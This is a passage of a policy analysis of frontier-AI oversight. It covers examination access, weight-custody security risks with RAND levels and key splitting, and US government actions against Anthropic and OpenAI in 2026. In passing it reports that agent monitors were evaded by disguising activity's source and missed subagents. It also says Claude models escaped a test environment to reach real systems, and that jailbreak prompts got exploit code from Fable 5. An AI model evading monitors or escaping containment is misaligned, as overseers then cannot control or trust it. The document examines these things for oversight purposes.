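In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. Changing a single setting could disguise the source of an agent's activity, making the monitors much less likely to check it. The monitors also missed the work of subagents (agents started by other agents) and could be fooled by simple tricks. A copy of the weights would not have revealed these flaws or the ones CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent.

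On-site work leaves examiners dependent on the company. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI agreed to seven questions and could redact any non-public information from the report. METR said that, except where noted, the report explained every important redaction. It also acknowledged that, while drafting and editing, it had considered whether its conduct might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing access.

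Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a narrow right for developers to redact. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have committed to hosting embedded evaluators. With the right permissions, these evaluators could also fine-tune a model and inspect its activations on the developer's own machines.

### A smaller model as a stand-in

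In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), who work at the AI company Martian, propose that developers publish a small "analog" of each frontier model. Outsiders could then examine the analog's weights without receiving the original's. The analog would have 0.5 to 5 per cent as many parameters as the original, or 5 to 50 billion for a trillion-parameter model. It would be trained on the same data and would also learn from the original's answers.

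Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, about 0.1 per cent of the cost of training a frontier model. Anyone could then study it, which would greatly increase the number of people looking for problems.

The proposal depends on findings from the small model carrying over to the large one. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers suppressed a backdoor in a model with 0.5 billion parameters by adjusting its activations. When they adapted the method to models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the backdoor's success rate fell from nearly 100 per cent to below 5 per cent. But those models were only three and six times as large as the first, while a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog.

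An analog would also reveal little about dangerous abilities, since its designers intend it to be less capable than the original. It would appear one to three months after the frontier model's release, too late to inform the decision to release it. Researchers could use the analog to develop tools and to find weaknesses worth checking in the original, but checking them would still require access to the original.

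### Which claims the evidence can support

The table below assumes that documents come from the developer, that the authority has the right weights and the staff to test them, and that any training records are complete.

| Claim | Documents | Black-box access | Weights | Weights with training records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has a certain size | The developer's figure, without proof | A rough estimate at best | An exact parameter count | An exact count, and a check on the reported training compute |
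| The model can or cannot do a dangerous task | The developer's own test results | Proof of abilities that appear in tests, but not that others are absent | Better evidence, from tests without filters and after fine-tuning | The same, plus a check on whether the model had seen the test questions in training |
| The model has no hidden aims | Almost nothing | Some aims that show in its answers, but narrow ones can escape | A better chance of finding some aims, but no proof of absence | The best chance so far, though still no proof |
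| The developer used certain training data | The developer's description | Fragments that the model repeats | More fragments and indirect clues | Direct inspection of the data |
| The model behaves safely in use | Promises and past results | A limit on the failure rate, if the tests resemble real use | A tougher search for failures, but little about the surrounding service | The same, with a better chance of finding causes, but no guarantee |

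## Security risks of holding copies of weights

An authority that keeps its own copy of a model's weights for testing could lose that copy to a thief.

### The argument from theft

The security case against deposits rests on four claims:

1. Nobody can recall stolen weights.
2. A thief can train away the safeguards.
3. Every further copy is one more place to steal from.
4. A custodian that holds several developers' models is a richer target than any one developer.

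If all four are true, compulsory deposits would make a dangerous model more likely to reach criminals or a hostile state, which oversight is supposed to prevent.

The claim about recall is hard to dispute for a closed model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research institute RAND (2024) explains that a thief needs only two more things to exploit stolen weights, computing power and the model's architecture, and might work out the architecture from the weights themselves. But the harm shrinks as other developers publish models that can do the same things, and a further copy adds no risk if the model's weights are already public.

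Fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's refusals, as the BadLlama experiment showed, and a thief can run the model without the filters used in the developer's service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage companies to deploy their models safely.

How much a thief gains also depends on what the deposit contains besides the weights. Material that makes a deposit more useful for oversight usually makes it more useful to a thief. The extra files that let a custodian rebuild a chatbot would also help a thief, and the training data covered by S. 2938 could help a thief build the next model.

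One more copy is a smaller change for a developer with millions of customers, which already keeps copies in several data centres, than for a developer with only one. But a custodian's copy is held by different staff, in different buildings and on different networks. Leading models have leaked through outsiders before, without anyone needing to break into the developer's systems. RAND counts one irreversible leak of a top model, and arguably a second. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it online. In January 2024 a compressed copy of a Mistral model appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

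### Recent incidents

No theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This is only mildly reassuring, because the owner may not notice a theft and a thief has little reason to announce one.

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an access key. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took weights or customer data, and that Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. But the route had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. *Closing the AI Security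 Gap*, which appears to describe the same breach, says an unauthorised group reached the model on the day its limited release began.

The contractors got the use of a model, not a copy of it, so Anthropic could shut them out.

Intruders can also now get help from AI. Anthropic (2026), in a threat intelligence report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, argues that attackers using AI at every stage of an intrusion are a greater danger than AI finding software flaws in bulk. This use of AI lets them work faster and against more targets with fewer people. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, reports that participants in a bug-hunting programme used Claude to break into ChatGPT in September. Defenders can use the same tools to find weaknesses first, but a custodian would have to keep up with attackers for as long as it held the weights.

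A model under test may itself break into computer systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the agents that attacked Hugging Face also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. In three other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after reaching the internet from a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces these incidents to a misconfiguration in a third party's evaluation environment. A custodian that runs a deposited model therefore has to contain the model as well as protect its weights from theft.

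Developers are responding. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. In November, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to work on new protections. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

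### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials, and defined five levels of protection for weights. Each level (SL) is based on the attackers a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or low-priority attempts | Weights kept only on servers, encryption, logs of sensitive access |
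| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Two independent layers of security, more than one person's approval for sensitive access, software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Four independent layers, isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight independent layers, storage on a completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material |

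The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that developing the missing measures might take about five years. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first version of a detailed standard for that level.

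Developers seem to be around the middle of the scale. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, as saying that neither company was fully at SL3.

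*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report. But Anthropic had already conceded the main point in its August risk report, where it wrote that its protections are not designed to stop state attackers with previously unknown methods or sophisticated insiders. The company also wrote that no frontier developer meets that higher standard.

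*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog post, describes the report's list of ten controls on weights, such as two-person approval and limits on outgoing data. The public version of the report redacts caveats on six of the controls without identifying which six. This illustrates Brundage and colleagues' broader point that outsiders have no reliable way to check developers' security claims.

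Anthropic also expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as developers close off other ways of copying a model's abilities. One of these is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. The growing incentive applies to weights held by a custodian as well as those held by a developer.

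### What a second copy adds

Suppose a developer has a 2 per cent chance of losing its weights to a thief in a given year, and an independent custodian with a copy also has a 2 per cent chance. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows the true ones. The chance that at least one of them loses the weights is

1 − (0.98 × 0.98) = 0.0396

or 3.96 per cent. If the custodian is less careful and has a 10 per cent chance, the total is

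1 − (0.98 × 0.90) = 0.118

or 11.8 per cent, almost six times the developer's risk alone.

Depositing a copy of the weights with a government agency adds to the total risk even if the agency is much better protected than the developer. An agency could plausibly be much better protected than a start-up, partly because it can keep a sealed copy offline, whereas a developer has to connect its model to customers. RAND thinks nobody can yet protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers. If the agency's risk were only 0.5 per cent and the developer's were 2 per cent, the total would be 2.49 per cent. It can't fall below 2 per cent, because the developer still has its copy.

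The agency could lower the total risk by improving the developer's security. Rosen wants the government to give AI companies classified threat assessments and specialist help. If such help halved the developer's risk to 1 per cent, the total with a 0.5 per cent custodian would be about 1.5 per cent, below the developer's original 2 per cent. But the government could give the same help without taking a copy, and the risk would then be 1 per cent.

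These calculations assume that thefts from the developer and the custodian are independent. In practice, both might face the same spies and depend on the same flawed software. Such overlap has little effect on the totals. If the individual risks are 2 and 10 per cent, the chance of at least one theft is between 10 and 12 per cent, however closely the two are linked.

The bigger problem is that making deposits can raise the developer's own risk. A developer that sends regular updates needs a route out of its secure systems and people with permission to use it. If this raised the developer's risk from 2 to 3 per cent, the total risk with a custodian whose own risk is 2 per cent would be 4.94 per cent instead of 3.96. An intruder might also find information in the custodian's files that helps them break into the developer's systems.

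Risk estimates for a single model also leave out how much one theft could take. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2 per cent annual risk of theft. The chance that all five lose their models in the same year is 0.02^5, or about one in 300 million. If one custodian with the same 2 per cent risk holds all five models, and a successful thief takes everything, that chance rises to 2 per cent. The custodian's risk may be higher still, because a state would presumably put more effort into stealing five frontier models than one.

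Splitting the deposits among several custodians would limit the loss from any one theft, but each custodian would need its own expensive defences. Keeping copies for less time would reduce the risk of theft. If a custodian with a 10 per cent yearly risk of theft borrowed a model for four weeks and then deleted it, this would add about 0.8 percentage points to that year's risk, instead of the 9.8 added by holding it all year, assuming the risk is constant through the year.

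### Whether governments guard secrets better

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. The records included what applicants for security clearances had said about their finances, health, relatives and foreign contacts. The hackers also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints and, in a related breach, the personnel records of about 4.2 million current and former federal employees. They had used a contractor's login details, and American officials suspected China.

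The agency had collected information in one place that a foreign intelligence service would value enormously, yet its inspector general had been warning about weak security for years. The breach shows that a government can assemble a very valuable collection without protecting it adequately. As with stolen weights, nobody could undo the loss, since people can't change their fingerprints or their past.

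Other agencies might do better than the personnel office. The NSA, which would get access to models under S. 5061, specializes in protecting secrets, but in 2013 a contractor, Edward Snowden, took a large number of its classified documents. Both Senate weights bills would name a custodian without setting a security standard, which would leave it to chance whether the weights get the NSA's level of protection or the personnel office's.

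Good defences against outsiders do little to stop an official with authorised access. In the early 1990s, Ronald Harris examined gambling software for flaws at the Nevada Gaming Control Board and had access to its source code. He used his position to rig slot machines so that he and an accomplice could collect winnings. He then used his knowledge of a keno game's software to predict its numbers, and in 1995 the accomplice won about $100,000 at an Atlantic City casino. Staff became suspicious, and the investigation led to Harris, who went to prison.

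Harris exploited access that he needed for his job, and he was caught because of the payout, not because the board was monitoring how he used that access. Someone who copied weights and sold them quietly might leave no comparable clue. A custodian would therefore need to require two people for every sensitive operation, log what they do, and have a third person review the logs.

RAND advises developers to cut the number of people with access to weights. Some of its experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unrealistic. Each custodian of a copy would add its own guards, engineers and examiners to the number of people with access.

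### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a way for the police to listen to encrypted phone calls. Manufacturers would install the Clipper chip, designed by the NSA, in telephones. The government would keep half of each chip's key at the standards agency NIST and half at the Treasury Department. Investigators with legal authority could ask for both halves and decrypt a suspect's calls.

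Few people bought the phones, partly because they didn't trust the government with the keys. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could block the government's access and still use the encryption, so the scheme could fail even if nobody stole a key. The administration had abandoned it by about 1996.

When American and British officials called for similar access again, Harold Abelson and fourteen other computer scientists and security experts replied in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). They made three main objections. Storing keys would reverse the good security practice of deleting them soon after use. The systems for granting access would add complexity, which would create more flaws. Whoever held the keys would be a concentrated target for attackers. They also asked what would happen when other governments demanded the same access.

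The Clipper chip is only partly comparable to weight escrow. Clipper would have exposed the private calls of ordinary people, whereas a weight deposit affects a small number of companies whose products may endanger others. The public therefore has a stronger claim to inspect a frontier model than to listen to a phone call. However, a phone user whose key leaks can protect future calls by getting a new phone, but a developer can't change the weights in a thief's copy.

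If five governments each required a copy of a model's weights, and each of the six holders, including the developer, had an independent 2 per cent yearly risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 11.4 per cent. Sharing one custodian would reduce the copies held outside the developer from five to one, but the governments would have to agree on who the custodian was and when it could release the weights.

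### Safer ways to arrange custody

An authority can choose how much it stores, and the safest choices usually give it the least to examine.

| Design | What a thief could take from the custodian | What the authority can do | Main cost to oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash only | A fingerprint, which is useless for running the model | Check that a file the developer produces later is the original | It has nothing to examine if the developer destroys the file |
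| Encrypted deposit, with the developer holding the key | An unreadable file | Keep a copy safe from loss | The developer can withhold or lose the key |
| Encrypted deposit, with the key split among five holders | An unreadable file and perhaps one share of the key | Open the file when three holders agree | Agreement takes time, and the copy may be out of date |
| Offline vault | The full weights, but only with physical access or an insider's help | Run private tests on isolated machines | It can't test live tools such as web search, and each update needs a delivery |
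| Examination at the developer's site | Examiners' notes and results, but no weights | Use whatever access the law or agreement provides | It depends on the developer's cooperation and records |

**Splitting the key.** The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a standard method in 1979. The developer encrypts the weights with a key, treats the key as a number K, picks two random numbers a and b, and calculates

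f(x) = K + ax + bx²

The first holder receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on up to f(5). Suppose K is 7, a is 3 and b is 2. The five shares are then 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Three points are enough to fix a curve of this kind, so any three holders can recover the key. The first three would calculate

K = (3 × 12) − (3 × 21) + 34 = 7

Two points are not enough, because a different curve passes through them for every possible key. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so two shares reveal nothing about the key.

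If each of the five holders has an independent 2 per cent chance of having its share stolen in a year, the chance that at least three shares are stolen is about 0.008 per cent, or one in 13,000. Even if each holder's risk is 10 per cent, that chance is only 0.86 per cent, and the thief would still need the encrypted file. The deposit can also still be recovered if any two shares are lost by accident.

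These odds depend on the holders being independent of one another. Both halves of a Clipper key would have gone to agencies that answered to the president. A better group for weights might be the developer, the safety authority, a court, an escrow company and a university. The authority would need other holders' agreement to open the deposit, but the developer alone could not block it. However, if all five used the same software to store their shares, a single flaw could expose every share.

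Splitting the key protects a deposit only while the deposit stays sealed. Once three holders combine their shares, the complete key exists in one place, and running the model on ordinary hardware requires decrypting the weights. The decrypted copy used for the examination then needs as much protection as any other copy.

**How long encryption lasts.** A thief who can't read an encrypted deposit today can keep it in case the encryption is later broken. Faisal reports that on 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that AI companies' undisclosed discoveries posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, and that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. Anthropic and OpenAI then said they were speeding up safeguards to stop people using their models to attack cryptography, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* (2026).

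Because the details are secret, custodians can't yet tell which deposits are at risk. They could encrypt future deposits with newer methods, but that would not protect a file somebody has already copied. However, the encryption only has to hold while the weights are dangerous in the wrong hands. This may be just a few years if openly available models catch up.

The authority could keep the weights in an offline vault, on machines with no connection to the outside world. This would have prevented the incident in which Claude, during a test, reached the internet through a misconfigured network. Examiners would have to work inside the vault, and the authority would have to buy enough chips to run the model there.

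If examiners needed a connection, the authority could make it very slow. A line that carries one megabit a second can transmit roughly 20,000 English words a second, far more than examiners could read, but would take about 185 days to send a 2-terabyte weight file. Some of RAND's experts called such limits extremely useful, while others called them ineffective. A thief could shorten the transfer by compressing the weights, and a speed limit would not stop anyone from physically removing a drive.

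If examiners inspect a model at the developer's site, nobody has to make another copy of its weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends confining a model's weights to a few physical locations, with security that another party can verify. The authority would then have fewer places to monitor, and examiners could check the site's security as well as the model. RUSI (2026), a British defence research institute, includes security in its definition of third-party evaluation.

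A dishonest visiting examiner could still try to copy the weights. Developers can reduce this risk by making examiners work through software that allows tests but not downloads. Hardware may eventually make these examinations safer. RAND recommends developing devices that run a model and return its answers without releasing the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that such devices could suit sensitive government work for which the protection in existing processors is too weak.

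Examiners also learn about weaknesses in a developer's security. After a METR employee found ways around Anthropic's internal monitoring, the company left descriptions of some weaknesses out of its public risk report. Even a one-page list of such weaknesses could help a thief reach the weights, so examiners need good security at their own offices even if they never keep a model there.

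## Safety oversight or state control

Officials who examine a model could misuse their position, even if the model is never stolen. Some critics argue that government review of frontier models mainly gives the state control over the companies that build them. Supporters reply that only the government can stop a dangerous release in time. In 2026, US officials forced one company's newest models off the market and slowed a rival's launch, which tested both arguments.

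### The case that review is mainly control

The critics' argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A government that examines models early gains power over when, and whether, developers release them.
2. If the criteria are secret or vague, officials can use that power for other ends, such as punishing a critic or helping a favoured company.
3. Officials learn little about safety from the examination.
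4. The review is therefore mainly an instrument of control.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, predicts that any regulatory choke point will "inevitably become a tool of political power". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, describes two ways this could happen. A president could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. He could also hold back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which his family had invested.

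These examples are hypothetical, and the possibility of abuse is not enough to support the conclusion. Tax inspectors can also abuse their powers, but most of their work is still collecting taxes. Critics also need to show that officials have used review for purposes other than safety, or that safety findings seldom affect their decisions. The claim that officials learn little is doubtful as a general rule, since CAISI found two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI then fixed.

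### The case that safety needs state power

Supporters of government review argue from different premises:

1. Some models can seriously harm people who never chose to use them.
2. A developer that profits from a release should not be the only judge of its safety.
3. Only a government can make an unwilling developer stop in time.
4. A government therefore needs to examine the most dangerous models early and be able to hold them back.

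Outsiders have a stake in frontier AI because models that can hack could be used against them. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos had found 23,019 software issues by June, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. A criminal could use such a model to help break into a hospital whose patients had never heard of the model. Any damages a court awarded those patients would come too late to prevent the attack.

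Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts much of this. In an essay published two days before the government acted against his company, he called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block a model if the tests showed it to be unacceptably risky, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

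Amodei's proposal assigns testing to one body and the power to block to another. Only a government can order a company to stop, but an independent laboratory can run the tests. Safety is also no reason to keep the criteria secret or to store a copy of the weights after testing.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides which models exceed the threshold.

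The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework by 1 August. It would let a developer ask whether a model in development was covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose those partners together, and the partners would use their early access to strengthen critical infrastructure. The public launch could come after the release to partners.

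Section 3(c) of the order rules out using these provisions to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argued that the order could not have created one anyway, because it cites no statute that would allow it and courts would quickly block a permit system without statutory authority.

The order refers only to "access" and does not mention weights. It asks for rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and use. That is more protection than either Senate weights bill would require, but agencies were to put the details in the framework, which the White House has not published. No public document shows whether officials have received the weights of any model under the review, or whether the framework would allow it.

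### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found prompts that got around Fable's safeguards. Given these prompts, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

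On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to a company statement reproduced in Daring Fireball's *U.S. Government Directs Anthropic to Shut Down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

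The government's account came mainly from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. The Atlantic Council reports that an unnamed senior official told Politico the controls were a last resort, used only because hours of pleading with Anthropic had failed. On this account, the episode closely fits the safety argument, because an outsider found a danger, the developer dismissed it, and the state stepped in within days.

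Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes the danger. The company tested at least eight other models, including some of its own weaker ones and one from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and found that all could write the same exploit. If so, switching off Fable did little to keep that ability from attackers. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government never published evidence that would let outsiders check it.

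Officials let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. That makes the shutdown harder to justify, although strong safeguards can still have a gap that needs fixing.

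The lifting came with conditions that went beyond the flaw. According to the Atlantic Council, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Lutnick also wrote on X that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to help with tests, and a lot of computing power. A dispute about one set of prompts had thus led to lasting, privately negotiated terms for models that did not yet exist.

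### Whether a chat is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein says this was the first time anyone had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

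U.S. export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this covers a chatbot, because users receive answers but not the weights or code. Export officials have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

Commerce could reply that a foreign company can copy a model's abilities through distillation, but the possibility of laborious copying does not seem to be enough to make something this kind of export. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that machines run, yet the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as this kind of export.

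Weights fit export law much better, because a person who receives them has the technology itself. But Anthropic keeps Fable's weights on its own servers, so controlling only the weights would have affected its foreign employees rather than its customers. Some of those employees might have been the people best able to fix the flaw. One customer, an American legal technology firm with Canadian developers, sued the government over the loss of service (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*).

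### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. After it showed officials its plans and the model's abilities, they asked for a limited launch. The company then released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes these partners as government-vetted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

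The GPT-5.6 case is stronger evidence than the Fable case that early access gives officials power over release. Officials acted against Fable after its launch, in response to a report from Amazon. They saw GPT-5.6 before its launch, then changed the launch without issuing a public order. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the nominally voluntary order had created an involuntary approval system, and took the two episodes as confirmation.

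OpenAI agreed to the request, but the government had just shut down a competitor's best product. Under the test set out earlier, the review works like a licence if officials can in practice refuse a launch, regardless of section 3(c).

The delay also weakens the suspicion that officials were singling out Anthropic, because they restricted its main rival two weeks later. It could have improved safety, for instance if the partners used those 12 days to repair software before criminals got the model. But the criteria are secret, so outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI had to show before officials agreed to a wider launch.

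### The unpublished framework

The White House announced in early August that its AI framework was finished. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. On 4 August, officials discussed the framework with more than a dozen companies. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the public still had not seen it in mid-October.

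The fullest public account comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter. They told the Wall Street Journal that the framework asks developers of closed American models to submit any with state-of-the-art hacking abilities for testing (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). They also said that companies and officials might disagree about which models qualify. Industry executives thought skipping the tests would be risky, especially if someone found a problem after release.

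Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that this is a system of soft compliance, in which companies cannot refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. Gao Ya's Yicai article, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), also reports that five Democratic senators had asked the administration to explain its criteria and its reasons for acting against Anthropic.

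Some secrecy is reasonable. If officials published their hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses worry the government most. But officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish who must take part, how long a review lasts and how a company can appeal.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework exempts models with open weights, and Gao Ya describes this as the position for now. The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds. An open model needs testing before release more than a closed one does, because officials cannot have it switched off later, whereas they were able to have Fable switched off.

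The administration may have thought that American open models were too weak to matter, or that testing would slow them down in competition with Chinese ones. A capability threshold would already leave out weak models, so a separate exemption only makes a difference once an open model is good enough at hacking to cross it, which is when testing would be most useful. The exemption does not fit the control argument well either, since officials gave up influence over large companies such as Nvidia.

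### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Like the June order, the accord is voluntary. The vice president presented it as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety.

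The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what each company then promised:

- by 31 December 2026, to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls;
- by 31 January 2027, to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

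The accord sets no date by which auditors must finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor that had not yet examined anything. The accord gives officials less direct power over a release than the June order did, so the argument about state control applies to it less. But it does little to address the worry that developers judge themselves, because each company chooses its auditor and can leave the accord.

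The chair of the task force, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence. Intelligence agencies have good reasons to study models that can hack, but they may also want to use them, which makes written limits on what they can use the models for more important.

### Evidence of other motives

The government's wider dispute with Anthropic is the best evidence for the claim that officials use security powers for other ends. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally keeps for foreign adversaries. In August, a federal judge in California found that this was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. But in September, in a case about a parallel designation under a different law, a divided appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that the Pentagon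 was justified in excluding Anthropic's models on security grounds, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

Those cases concern what the Pentagon buys and do not show why Commerce shut down Fable. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth linked the two by celebrating the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* complained that nobody could tell whether the government had shut Fable down for safety reasons or in "an attempt to crush a company it dislikes". A published standard would have helped the government too, because if officials had acted for good reasons, they could have pointed to the rule that Fable broke.

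The control argument is weakest on what officials learn. The government pressed Anthropic to close a gap in its safeguards, and CAISI tested the result. But Amazon brought the gap to light, even though Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years. On the public record, the government's early access contributed less to safety in this case than its power to act on someone else's discovery.

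The safety argument also has a gap, because a government that can act quickly may still act disproportionately. The order cut off all users of both models for at least two weeks, including organisations using Mythos to defend their networks. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government lacks both a standard way to evaluate models and milder remedies. For example, officials might have ordered Anthropic to block the reported technique within a few days.

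Many of the critics accept that a government needs some such power. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with disclosure and court review. The James Madison Institute would rely on voluntary testing by CAISI a few weeks before release, which needs no new law. But the GPT-5.6 case showed that a company may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request from a government that has just shut down its rival. A statute that defined the power could give officials less room to pressure companies than a voluntary programme with no public rules.

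### Whether weights are speech

In the United States, oversight must comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech, a constraint that the Chinese and European regimes do not face in the same form. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before someone publishes. If weights are speech, which the Supreme Court has never decided, requiring a licence to release them could be unconstitutional.

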